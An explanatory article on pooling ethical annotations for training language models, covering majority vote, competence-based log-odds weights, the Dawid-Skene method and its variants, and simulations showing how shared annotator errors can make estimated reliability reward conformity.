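# Weighting ethical labels from annotators of unequal expertise and reliability

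## Who labels ethical questions for language models, and why their labels are pooled

Weighting ethical labels means giving some people's judgements more influence than others' when several people have judged the same ethical question. Developers steer language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by training them on human judgements of their outputs. The people who supply these judgements, called annotators, range from moral philosophers to online workers paid by the task, and they differ in what they know and how carefully they work. They also disagree with one another, so a developer who wants one answer to each question has to combine their labels.

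The simplest way to pool labels is to give each annotator one vote. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published an alternative that estimates the correct labels and each annotator's error rates together, using only the labels. Such methods may give annotators more weight for agreeing with the majority rather than for judging well. It is hard to tell whether this has happened on ethical questions, because they seldom have agreed right answers.

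### From a label to a reward model

An ethical label is an annotator's recorded judgement on an ethical question about a text or a model's output, such as the word "acceptable" or "harmful", or a choice of the better of two answers. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, built an early dataset of more than 130,000 examples. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote many of the scenarios, including some in which the narrator does something clearly wrong. Other workers relabelled the examples, and the researchers discarded examples with low agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. The dataset therefore records judgements that most of its English-speaking annotators shared, and does not address what to do when annotators differ.

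Chatbot developers cannot avoid ethical questions, because users ask about divisive topics too. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how human judgements enter training through reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF), the dominant method for training on such judgements. Annotators rank several outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmlessness. Where more than one annotator has ranked the same outputs, the developer pools their rankings. The developer then uses the pooled results to train a reward model, a second model that can score any output, including those no annotator has seen. Finally, the developer uses those scores to train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimization, have no reward model but still train on human preferences, so developers who use them must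 also decide how to pool rankings.

Errors in pooling can spread to conversations that nobody has checked. For example, if the pooled labels favour confident advice over correct advice, the reward model will tend to score confident advice highly in those conversations too.

### Four groups of annotators and one question

Suppose a hospital doctor tells a chatbot that a patient's daughter has called to ask for her father's diagnosis. The father is lucid and has asked the doctor not to tell his family. The chatbot advises telling the daughter anyway, because she will probably be looking after him. Annotators must label this advice "acceptable" or "harmful".

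Domain specialists know the consequences of an action in their field and the duties of their profession. A British doctor would think of *Confidentiality*, the guidance of the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom. Under this guidance, a doctor may encourage a patient who refuses disclosure to reconsider, but must respect the refusal if the patient has the capacity to decide. The exception is disclosure in the public interest, for example where silence would expose other people to a risk of death or serious harm. That exception does not apply here, so the doctor labels the advice "harmful". The label might change if the patient lacked capacity and had never objected, because the GMC considers it reasonable to assume that such a patient would want those closest to him to know his general condition and prognosis. Developers already draw on this sort of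 knowledge. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes a medical benchmark in which expert reviewers check a model's answers against criteria that carry positive or negative points.

Ethicists know arguments and principles. One of them might also choose "harmful", but because the chatbot gave a bad reason. The burden of care may entitle the daughter to receive help, but that does not mean she may override her father's choice. Another ethicist, more concerned with outcomes, might think the daughter's need to prepare outweighs the father's wish and choose "acceptable". For *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote about 23,000 criteria for good and bad reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. They weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important).

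Software engineers who work on the chatbot know how it operates and what the company's policy says. One engineer might label the advice "acceptable" because the chatbot revealed no personal data, as the policy requires. Another might label it "harmful" because the chatbot cannot check whether the user is a doctor or whether the caller is the daughter.

Crowdworkers, who are paid by the task online, know ordinary norms and bring varied experience. One who nursed a dying parent may find it cruel not to tell the daughter, while another who once hid an illness from a domineering relative may find the chatbot's advice alarming.

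The groups overlap, since a nurse may do crowdwork in the evenings, and belonging to a group doesn't prove that someone has the knowledge associated with it. A label also doesn't show the annotator's reason for choosing it. The doctor, the first ethicist and the second engineer all wrote "harmful", each for a different reason, and they would disagree on a slightly different case. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a comparison of human and model judgements, annotators recorded both their verdicts and the moral considerations behind them, which makes such differences visible.

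### Competence, self-consistency and agreement

An annotator's competence, self-consistency and agreement with others are easy to confuse. Competence is the probability that the annotator gives the correct label, assuming there is one. Self-consistency is the extent to which the annotator gives the same or compatible answers to the same or similar questions. Agreement is how often the annotator's labels match other people's. Conformity is agreement with the majority of the pool, whether or not the majority is right.

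An invented example shows how they differ. In ten cases like the one above, a lucid patient has refused disclosure and nobody else is in danger. Suppose that "harmful" is the correct label for all ten, but that most of the pool believes families have a right to know and answers "acceptable" every time. Annotators may also answer "cannot tell", and each sees the ten cases twice, some weeks apart.

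- Annotator A knows the rule but tires easily. On each pass A labels seven cases "harmful" and three "cannot tell", and the three lapses fall on different cases the second time.
- Annotator B answers "cannot tell" to everything.
- Annotator C shares the majority's belief and is as tired as A, with seven answers of "acceptable" and three of "cannot tell" on each pass, the lapses again falling on different cases.

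| Annotator | Correct on each pass | Same label both times | Matches the majority on each pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| B | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| C | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Accuracy and consistency are not fully separate. An annotator who was always right would also be perfectly self-consistent, because the correct answer to a repeated question stays the same. But a self-consistent annotator can still be wrong, as B shows.

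Self-consistency still appeals to developers because they can measure it without an expert. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a procedure that shows annotators some items twice and compares the two labels. This check catches carelessness but misses errors an annotator makes consistently. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator without medical expertise who sees the true claim that a lack of vitamin D can raise the risk of bone fractures and marks it false both times.

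How much annotators appear to differ in reliability can depend on the standard used to define an error. Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four annotators labelled each of 500 items, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, and reviewed the labels two months later. When the researchers counted every departure from the consensus as an error, the tendency to err varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on a log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). When they counted only the labels that annotators later rejected as their own mistakes, it varied more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). The task was not an ethical one, but the same choice of standard arises for ethical labels.

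A developer would most like to know how competent each annotator is, but competence depends on there being a correct label, and sometimes there may not be one. If one person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, Chew and colleagues allow that each may be applying a coherent standard. Expertise does not always remove the difficulty. In a check on the *MoReBench* criteria, experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions about the same 30 cases, and the two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. The criteria could separate good reasoning from bad, but they did not favor either of two well-argued conclusions.

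### Majority vote and unequal competence

Under majority vote, every annotator counts equally and the most common label wins. The classic argument for it is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem applies to a choice between two options, one of them correct. If all voters are equally competent, each is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. Three annotators who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time, and five produce one 84% of the time.

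Equal competence does a lot of work in that argument. Suppose a doctor is right about confidentiality 90% of the time and votes alongside two crowdworkers who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is correct if all three are right or if any two are:

(0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6) + 2 × (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.792

The vote is right 79% of the time, so the developer would have done better to ask only the doctor. But if the crowdworkers are right 80% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time, more often than the doctor. Adding less competent annotators can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on how much less competent they are. Unequal weights are a compromise between counting everyone equally and excluding the less competent annotators. With them, the doctor can outvote two less competent colleagues but still lose to a large number of them.

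These sums assume that the annotators err independently, and often they will not. People who have read the same misleading article tend to make the same mistake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence and shared concepts among the common causes that push votes in one direction. The sums also assume that the figures of 90% and 60% are known, but a developer has only an estimated reliability for each annotator, a number used as a stand-in for competence. If a method derives that number from agreement with the rest of the pool, C would get a high weight and A a low one in the example of the ten cases, even though A was right most of the time and C was never right.

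### What the labels are for

Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotation can play. Only one fits the argument so far, which has treated a label as a report on something that is already the case.

In the extension role, annotators apply the developer's own judgement to cases that the developer has no time to decide. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to their own preferences, and that they answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. A developer who disagrees with an annotator in this role has no reason to give way. In the evidence role, annotators give the developer reasons to believe something, such as that an output is harmful, and it would be irrational for the developer to ignore those reasons. In the authority role, the labels bind the developer to some degree because of who the annotators are.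 Coyne likens such a pool to a "mini-legislature". The pool can acquire an authority that a lone annotator lacks if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the developer consents to be bound.

Weighting labels by annotators' competence makes sense when the labels are treated as evidence. If there is a fact about whether telling the daughter would breach the doctor's duty, a label from someone who is usually right about such duties is better evidence than a guess, and counting their labels equally loses that information. The fact need not be independent of all human opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a standard constructed by a society is enough, as long as it existed before the vote. A professional rule on confidentiality meets that condition.

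The choice of annotators and the way their labels are pooled should depend, though, on what the labels are evidence of. Medical training is little help in estimating how many people would find the chatbot's advice callous. For a question about the community's views, Coyne recommends annotators who represent the population or are sensitive to its preferences, and a pooled result that keeps the split, such as 40% against 60%, rather than a single winning label. The developer is then trying to measure unusual opinions as well as common ones, so giving an annotator a low weight for holding an unusual opinion would distort the result.

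A developer who wants labels to extend its own judgement may also weight them unequally, but by how faithfully each annotator follows that judgement. The engineer who drafted the policy would get the most weight, and a doctor who followed the GMC against that policy would lose some. One defence is that the developer has rights over its product and is responsible for the harm the product does, both of which Coyne counts in favour of extension. But these weights don't measure how well annotators judge ethical questions, unless the developer itself wants to follow an independent standard such as medical ethics. In that case, the developer should look for competence in medical ethics.

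Weighting labels by competence is hardest to justify where the labels carry authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people may be more competent than others but still rejects rule by the competent. He argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could rightly object. A developer might instead weight labels unequally for reasons of fairness, such as giving a small minority more influence than its numbers would bring, but would then have to argue that the weights are fair.

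Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, attribute the appeal of authority to uncertainty. Reasonable people disagree about what is right and even about whether there is a single right answer, so a developer cannot justify a model's constraints by showing that they are correct. Letting the affected people decide is meant to provide a political justification instead. Some defenders of this approach add, citing Condorcet's jury theorem, that large groups are more likely to be right. Steingrüber and Baum reply that supporters of expert rule can apply the same theorem to a vote among experts, and that the theorem assumes an objectively correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that led people to want a vote. Competence weights face the second problem too, because a developer who holds that a question has no correct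 answer cannot weight annotators by how often they answer it correctly.

Coyne thinks the roles of evidence and authority often go together. People may have reason to accept a jury's verdict, for example, both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members were chosen at random. Authority and extension do not go together, since a pool selected for agreeing with the developer is not independent of it. Coyne advises splitting a broad question into parts and pooling the labels for each part separately. For the chatbot's advice, a developer could ask doctors whether disclosure would breach a professional duty and weight their labels by competence. It could ask a representative sample whether the advice seems callous and record how opinions divide, and it could decide for itself what tone the chatbot should take with a worried doctor.

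## Theory: weights for known competence, and the Dawid-Skene method for unknown competence

Suppose a developer treats ethical labels as evidence about a yes-or-no question and knows how competent each annotator is. If the annotators err independently, probability theory determines the best weights for their labels. When competence is unknown, the developer can estimate it with the Dawid-Skene method, or with later variants that add assumptions about effort, difficulty or training.

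### The best weights when competence is known

Take an output that is either harmful or acceptable, with both equally likely before anyone reads it. An annotator with competence p calls a harmful output "harmful" with probability p, and calls an acceptable output "harmful" with probability 1 − p. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the label "harmful" multiplies the odds that the output is harmful by p/(1 − p). The label "acceptable" divides the odds by the same number. If the annotators err independently, the developer can combine these numbers by multiplication. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition and give each annotator the weight

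w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The developer adds up the weights of the annotators who chose each label and picks the label with the larger total. That label is more likely to be correct than the other, so no other rule for combining the same annotations can pick the correct label more often.

| Competence | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.405 |
| 0.8 | 1.386 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 |

An annotator who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, because their labels are no more informative than coin flips. An annotator who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, which counts each of their labels as evidence for the opposite label. For example, someone who is right only 10% of the time gets a weight of −2.197.

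An ethicist with a competence of 0.9 outvotes five unanimous crowdworkers with competences of 0.6, whose weights add up to 2.027, but loses to six, whose weights add up to 2.433. The ethicist is right with probability 0.54 against five and 0.44 against six. But six such crowdworkers all agree on only about 5% of outputs. The developer would need about 40 of them for their majority vote to be right as often as the ethicist.

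The same weights apply to the earlier example of a doctor who votes with two crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers are right 60% of the time, the doctor outweighs both together, so the weighted vote always follows the doctor and is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for majority vote. If the crowdworkers are right 80% of the time, together they outweigh the doctor, and the weighted vote gives the same results as majority vote.

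Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace the study of such rules to Condorcet and credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, with proving that these weights are optimal. When all competences are equal and above one half, the weights are equal too, and *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) derives simple majority vote as the best rule. Berend and Kontorovich also show that the weighted vote's chance of error is at most e^(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (p − 1/2) × w over all annotators. The ethicist adds 0.88 to that sum, and each crowdworker adds 0.04.

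Nitzan and Paroush had in mind people with the same objectives but different abilities, such as the three department heads of a firm. Annotators of ethical questions may not share objectives. If a doctor labels according to professional duty and a crowdworker according to kindness, they are answering different questions, and we can't compare them using a single measure of competence.

The formula also gives each annotator a single weight, which assumes that they err equally often in both directions. Dietrich, in an article for *Social Choice and Welfare*, describes the general form, in which a label's weight is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability if the output is harmful and its probability if the output is acceptable. For example, a cautious annotator might say "harmful" for 95% of harmful outputs and 40% of acceptable ones. A "harmful" label from this annotator adds only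 ln(0.95/0.40) = 0.865 to the case for "harmful", while an "acceptable" label adds ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.485 to the case for "acceptable".

### Estimating competence from tests and from other annotators

A developer who has questions with known answers can estimate competence from test scores, but the weights are sensitive to errors in those estimates. Someone who gets ten out of ten would receive an infinite weight and outvote any number of colleagues. An annotator who gets 80 out of 100 could plausibly have a competence from 0.72 to 0.88, which gives a weight from 0.94 to 1.99. Berend and Kontorovich point out that no rule based on test scores is best for every possible set of competences. For small tests, they analyse a less extreme weight, the share of correct answers minus one half. This weight is always finite, but it cannot take full advantage of a single outstanding expert.

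Where there are no known answers, the developer could compare annotators with one another. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models experts who judge their peers in this way. On a yes-or-no question, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so a judge with competence q will perceive an expert with competence p as having a competence of

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A judge with a competence of 0.8 therefore rates an expert of 0.9 at 0.74, which is too low but still well above one half. A judge with a competence of 0.3 rates the same expert at 0.34 and rates another person with a competence of 0.3 at 0.58, so judges who are worse than chance rank their peers in reverse order.

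### The Dawid-Skene method

Several clinicians who take the same patient's history may record different answers, and it may be impossible to find out the true answer. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each clinician's error rates without knowing the true answers.

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often that annotator gives each label for each true label. The cautious annotator's matrix, for example, would have a row for harmful outputs (95% "harmful", 5% "acceptable") and a row for acceptable ones (40% "harmful", 60% "acceptable"). The model also assumes conditional independence, which means that among items with the same true label, knowing one annotator's errors doesn't help predict another's.

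The developer could find the confusion matrices by counting if the true labels were known, and could use Bayes' rule to find the probability of each true label if the matrices were known. The Dawid-Skene method starts with a guess and alternates between these two calculations. Let A_m(l | k) be the probability that annotator m gives label l when the true label is k, π_k the share of items whose true label is k, and q_i(k) the current probability that item i has true label k.

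To estimate the labels (the E-step, for "expectation"), the developer computes for each item

q_i(k) = π_k × ∏ A_m(l_im | k) ÷ Σ_k′ [π_k′ × ∏ A_m(l_im | k′)]

Here l_im is the label that annotator m gave to item i, and ∏ multiplies over everyone who labelled that item. The division makes the probabilities add up to one.

To estimate the error rates (the M-step, for "maximisation"), the developer counts labels but lets each item count in proportion to its current probability:

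A_m(l | k) = sum of q_i(k) over the items that m labelled l ÷ sum of q_i(k) over all the items that m labelled

π_k = average of q_i(k) over all items

The new error rates then go back into the first formula, and the cycle repeats. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". In a university lecture, *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise (Part II)*, Zhao (2026) starts from majority vote and expects the figures to settle after 5 to 20 rounds, with most of the change in the first two or three.

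The method can overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and the rest to category 2. Two annotators choose category 1 for an item and one chooses category 2. If the item belongs to category 1, the probabilities of their three labels are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1. If it belongs to category 2, they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. The first formula compares

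0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 with 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

and gives category 1 a probability of only 0.11. Part of the reason is that category 1 is rare, but even if the categories were equally common, its probability would be only 0.34. The two annotators who chose category 1 often do so wrongly, while the third seldom misses it.

An annotator whose labels don't depend on the truth has no influence, because the same factor appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Annotator B in the earlier example, who answered "cannot tell" to everything, would therefore have no influence despite being perfectly self-consistent.

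### One round by hand

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each label ten outputs as harmful or acceptable. All three agree on six. Ana is the lone dissenter on one output, Ben on one and Chloe on two. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that harmful and acceptable outputs are equally common and that each annotator has a single accuracy, the same for both labels. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues call this simplified version the one-coin model in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024).

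The method starts by assuming that the majority is always right, which gives Ana and Ben accuracies of 0.9 and Chloe an accuracy of 0.8. An accuracy of 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9, and one of 0.8 multiplies them by 4.

| Who dissents | Outputs | Odds that the majority label is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 9 × 9 × 4 = 324 | 0.997 |
| Ana | 1 | 9 × 4 ÷ 9 = 4 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 1 | 9 × 4 ÷ 9 = 4 | 0.8 |
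| Chloe | 2 | 9 × 9 ÷ 4 = 20.25 | 0.953 |

The next step is to recompute the accuracies. Ana gets 0.997 for each unanimous output, 0.2 for the output on which she dissented, 0.8 for Ben's dissent and 0.953 for each of Chloe's:

Ana: (6 × 0.997 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 2 × 0.953) ÷ 10 = 0.889

Ben's figure is the same. Chloe gets 0.047 for each of her two dissents:

Chloe: (6 × 0.997 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 2 × 0.047) ÷ 10 = 0.768

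Further rounds change little, and the accuracies settle at 0.887, 0.887 and 0.758. A developer can also calculate these final values directly from how often each pair agreed. The formula for perceived competence implies that if two annotators agree at rate a, then 2a − 1 equals the product of their values of 2p − 1. Ana and Ben agree on eight outputs, which gives 0.6, and each agrees with Chloe on seven, which gives 0.4. For Ana, (2p − 1)² is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 0.6, so p is 0.887. For Chloe, it is 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.267, so p is 0.758.

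The calculation uses only how often the annotators agreed. It doesn't use the content of the ten outputs, and the figures would be the same if all three annotators had been wrong about the six on which they agreed. Chloe's estimated reliability is lower because she dissented more often, but whether that makes her a worse judge depends on the model's assumptions holding. In this small example, the method chooses the majority label for all ten outputs, so it changes the developer's confidence in the labels but not the labels.

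### Effort and difficulty

The basic model treats every item as equally hard and offers no account of why annotators err. Two well-known variants add one.

Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE) adds the possibility that an annotator is not trying. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) describes the model as giving each annotator a credibility θ. The annotator gives the true label with probability θ, and otherwise picks each label at a fixed personal rate, regardless of the item. Suppose an annotator has a θ of 0.6 and, when not trying, picks "acceptable" 80% of the time and "harmful" the rest. This annotator would label acceptable outputs correctly with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, but harmful ones with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68.

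This model suits a pool in which some people click at random to get paid, but it suits ethical disagreement less well because it cannot represent a careful annotator with a mistaken view. If an ethicist keeps disagreeing with the inferred labels, the ethicist's θ falls, just as it would for someone who hadn't read the outputs.

The Generative model of Labels, Abilities and Difficulties (GLAD) adds a number for each item. The probability that an annotator labels an item correctly is

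p = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the annotator's ability and β, which is always positive, is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right with probability 0.998 on an item with an ease of 3, 0.88 at an ease of 1 and 0.60 at an ease of 0.2. The log-odds weight ln(p/(1 − p)) is then simply αβ. A hard item shrinks everyone's weight by the same proportion, so once the abilities are fixed, difficulty changes how confident the result is but not which label wins. It does affect the estimates of ability, since dissent costs an annotator less on an item that split the pool than on one that looked easy. A lone dissenter who is right about an apparently easy case therefore loses more ability than one who is right about a case that everyone found hard.

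In GLAD, an able annotator's chance of being right approaches one half as items get harder, but never falls below it. The model can therefore represent questions on which people guess, but not questions that able people usually get wrong. *Aggregating and Learning from Multiple Annotators* (Paun and Simpson, 2021) explains that item response models, which come from educational testing, can represent both because they subtract difficulty from ability. For example, with an ability of 1 and a difficulty of 2, the chance of a correct label is 1/(1 + e), or 27%.

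In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to six crowdsourced datasets with known answers, once using the answers and once without them. On most datasets the two sets of estimates were highly correlated, although estimating without the answers seemed to become harder as the models gained parameters. This is good evidence that annotators' ability can be estimated from their agreement when the crowd is usually right, but it does not show that the crowd is usually right about ethical questions. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) also model how well an item separates good annotators from poor ones and how easy it is to guess. They call what their model infers "consensus categories", a more cautious term than "true labels".

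### How a credential can enter

None of these models uses information about an annotator's training. A developer can include it through a prior, a probability distribution over error rates chosen before seeing the labels. For an annotator with a single accuracy, a convenient prior works like adding imaginary earlier answers to their record. If it adds one right answer and one wrong one, an annotator who gets ten out of ten has an estimated reliability of 11/12 and a weight of 2.398. Without the prior, the weight would be infinite.

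A stronger prior can give more weight to a whole group's labels. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and video, used the Dawid-Skene method to combine labels from crowdworkers and in-house experts. The experts had no record as crowdworkers, so it added 50 imaginary counts to the correct-label entries of the experts' confusion matrices. This gave their labels extra weight from the first round.

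Imaginary labels matter less as real labels accumulate. If a developer credits an ethicist with 50 imaginary labels, 45 of them right, and the ethicist's real labels then match the inferred ones 60% of the time, the ethicist's estimated accuracy starts at 90% and falls toward 60%.

| Real labels | Estimated reliability | Weight | Unanimous crowdworkers (competence 0.6) needed to outvote the ethicist |
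|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45/50 = 0.900 | 2.197 | 6 |
| 20 | 57/70 = 0.814 | 1.478 | 4 |
| 100 | 105/150 = 0.700 | 0.847 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 645/1,050 = 0.614 | 0.465 | 2 |

The table assumes that the inferred labels stay fixed, but the ethicist's high initial weight would shift some of them towards the ethicist's own answers, especially if few other people had labelled the same items. In a large pool this effect is small, and after a thousand labels the prior hardly matters. The prior's fading is desirable if the ethicist was overrated, but if the rest of the pool is wrong, it removes the influence that the developer wanted the ethicist to have.

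Models can also share parameters across annotators. Paun and colleagues describe a hierarchical version of the Dawid-Skene method that pulls each annotator's estimates towards the population average, most strongly for people who have labelled little. Paun and Simpson present a model with several communities of annotators, each with its own typical confusion matrix. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it placed 88% of annotators in a community of good annotators and 12% in one biased towards answering that the sentence did not follow. The model formed these communities from patterns in the labels, without using information about the annotators' qualifications.

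A developer could instead group annotators by training, so that ethicists share one average and engineers another. But the labels would still determine each average. If ethicists as a group match the inferred labels 60% of the time, a newly hired ethicist starts with an estimated reliability of about 0.6, so the credential could count against its holder. To make a credential count permanently, the developer would have to fix the ethicists' error rates or increase the imaginary labels in proportion to the real ones. Either way, the developer would need other evidence to justify the figures.

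### When labels can reveal error rates

Even with unlimited labels, the method can recover the true error rates only under certain conditions. One is that there are enough annotators, which for a yes-or-no question means at least three. Each annotator has two error rates, one for each true label, and the share of harmful outputs is also unknown. With two annotators there are five unknowns, but their labels can combine in only four ways, whose frequencies must add up to one, so the data give only three independent numbers. With three annotators there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

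Hanada and Futami (2026) give more exact conditions in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*. One or two annotators are generally not enough, but three are enough if they err independently and their labels depend at least somewhat on the truth. Two can be enough if the developer can sort the items into two groups with different shares of positive cases and each annotator has the same error rates in both groups.

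Annotators must also label some of the same items. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, proved that a developer can recover confusion matrices from pairs of annotators who share items, provided that each label has at least one annotator who recognises it well. They suggest distributing items so that every pair of annotators shares some, which doesn't require anyone to label them all. If a developer sent hard cases only to ethicists and easy ones only to crowdworkers, the two groups would have no items in common. The method could still estimate reliability within each group, but the labels alone would not show how the groups compare.

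Some algorithms need more overlap than others. The 2024 survey by Ibrahim and colleagues reports results for 800 pairs of sentences labelled by 164 crowdworkers, most of whom labelled only a small share of the pairs. Majority vote was wrong on 10.3% of the pairs and the Dawid-Skene method on 7.3%. An algorithm that requires every annotator to label every item was wrong on 49.1%, about as often as guessing.

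Conditional independence is harder to satisfy. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives the extreme case of voters who always vote alike, so that together they are no more accurate than one of them alone. The Dawid-Skene method would count their votes as independent evidence. More generally, the method recovers a hidden division of the items that explains why annotators agree. If annotators differ mainly over how much say families should have, that division may reflect views about the family's role rather than harm. Adding item difficulty to the model relaxes the assumption somewhat, but *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether labels alone can determine the parameters of these more complex models.

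Even when all these conditions hold, the labels fit two opposite solutions equally well. If Ana, Ben and Chloe have accuracies of 0.887, 0.887 and 0.758, the probability of every pattern of labels stays the same when the developer reverses all the true labels and replaces those accuracies with 0.113, 0.113 and 0.242, so more data cannot decide between the two. Developers usually choose by assuming that most annotators are better than chance. They often make this assumption without stating it, by starting from majority vote, which leads to the solution in which the majority is mostly right. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) makes the same assumption by starting from confusion matrices in which annotators are almost always right. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many annotators consistently give wrong answers, the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies".

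A developer doesn't have to side with the majority, though. Hanada and Futami point out that it is enough to assume that one designated annotator is right more often than wrong. Suppose a doctor usually disagrees with the pool about confidentiality, and the developer knows from other evidence that the doctor is right more than half the time. The developer should then choose the solution in which most of the pool is wrong. This works only if the others' errors are independent. If they are wrong because they share a belief about families, both solutions may be wrong.

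## Simulations: when estimated reliability measures conformity

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the correct labels and each annotator's competence, and can then check whether a method recovers them. The Dawid-Skene method does well when the simulated annotators err independently, but it can rank worse annotators above better ones when many of them share an error.

### Six crowdworkers and two ethicists

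Suppose six crowdworkers and two ethicists each label 100 outputs as harmful or acceptable. The ethicists label all 100 correctly. The crowdworkers label 70 correctly, but the correct labels for the other 30 depend on what a patient's family is entitled to know. All six crowdworkers hold the same mistaken belief about that, so they give the same wrong label to all 30.

The method starts from majority vote, which matches the crowdworkers' label on every output. Against those labels, each crowdworker has an accuracy of 1.0 and each ethicist 0.7. The method then uses these accuracies to re-estimate the labels. It treats anyone with an accuracy of 1.0 as never wrong, so it gives the crowdworkers' label a probability of one on every disputed output, and the accuracies don't change. The final labels are right 70% of the time, the same as majority vote, and the developer now has figures that appear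 to show the ethicists are the weaker judges.

Softening the extreme accuracies doesn't help. If the developer adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each annotator's record, each crowdworker gets a weight of 4.6 and each ethicist 0.8. The crowdworkers then outvote the ethicists in every dispute, with a total weight of 27.7 to 1.7.

The reversed solution also fits the labels better than the true one. A standard measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed labels. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. An annotator who always matches the supposed truth costs nothing, while one who matches it on 70 outputs and departs from it on 30 costs

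−(70 ln 0.7 + 30 ln 0.3) = 61.1 nats

| | If the crowdworkers are right | If the ethicists are right |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' accuracy | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Ethicists' accuracy | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Nats lost | 2 × 61.1 = 122 | 6 × 61.1 = 367 |

The likelihood favours the larger group's labels, because treating them as correct leaves fewer annotators with errors. Seven ethicists would have beaten six crowdworkers for the same reason, whichever group was right. The crowdworkers still win if the model estimates separate error rates for harmful and acceptable outputs. If 50 of the outputs are harmful and the crowdworkers call 30 of those acceptable, the loss is 156 nats when the crowdworkers' labels are treated as correct and 271 nats when the ethicists' are. Both figures include a term for how common each label is.

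More data of the same kind makes the problem worse. With 1,000 outputs in the same proportions, the crowdworkers' lead grows from 244 nats to 2,443. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a way to combine scores from language models acting as judges, analyses a different violation of the Dawid-Skene method's assumptions, in which quality varies continuously instead of falling into classes. There too, the method finds the values that maximise the likelihood, which need not give the most accurate scores.

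A developer who started from the ethicists' labels could get the opposite result. Without imaginary answers, the method would keep estimating the ethicists' accuracy at 1.0 and the crowdworkers' at 0.7. With imaginary answers and only 100 outputs, it still ends up favoring the crowdworkers' labels. The probability it gives to the ethicists' labels on the disputed outputs falls from 0.99 in the first round to 0.81 in the fourth and 0.22 in the fifth. With 1,000 outputs, it continues to favor the ethicists' labels, so the result depends on the starting point.

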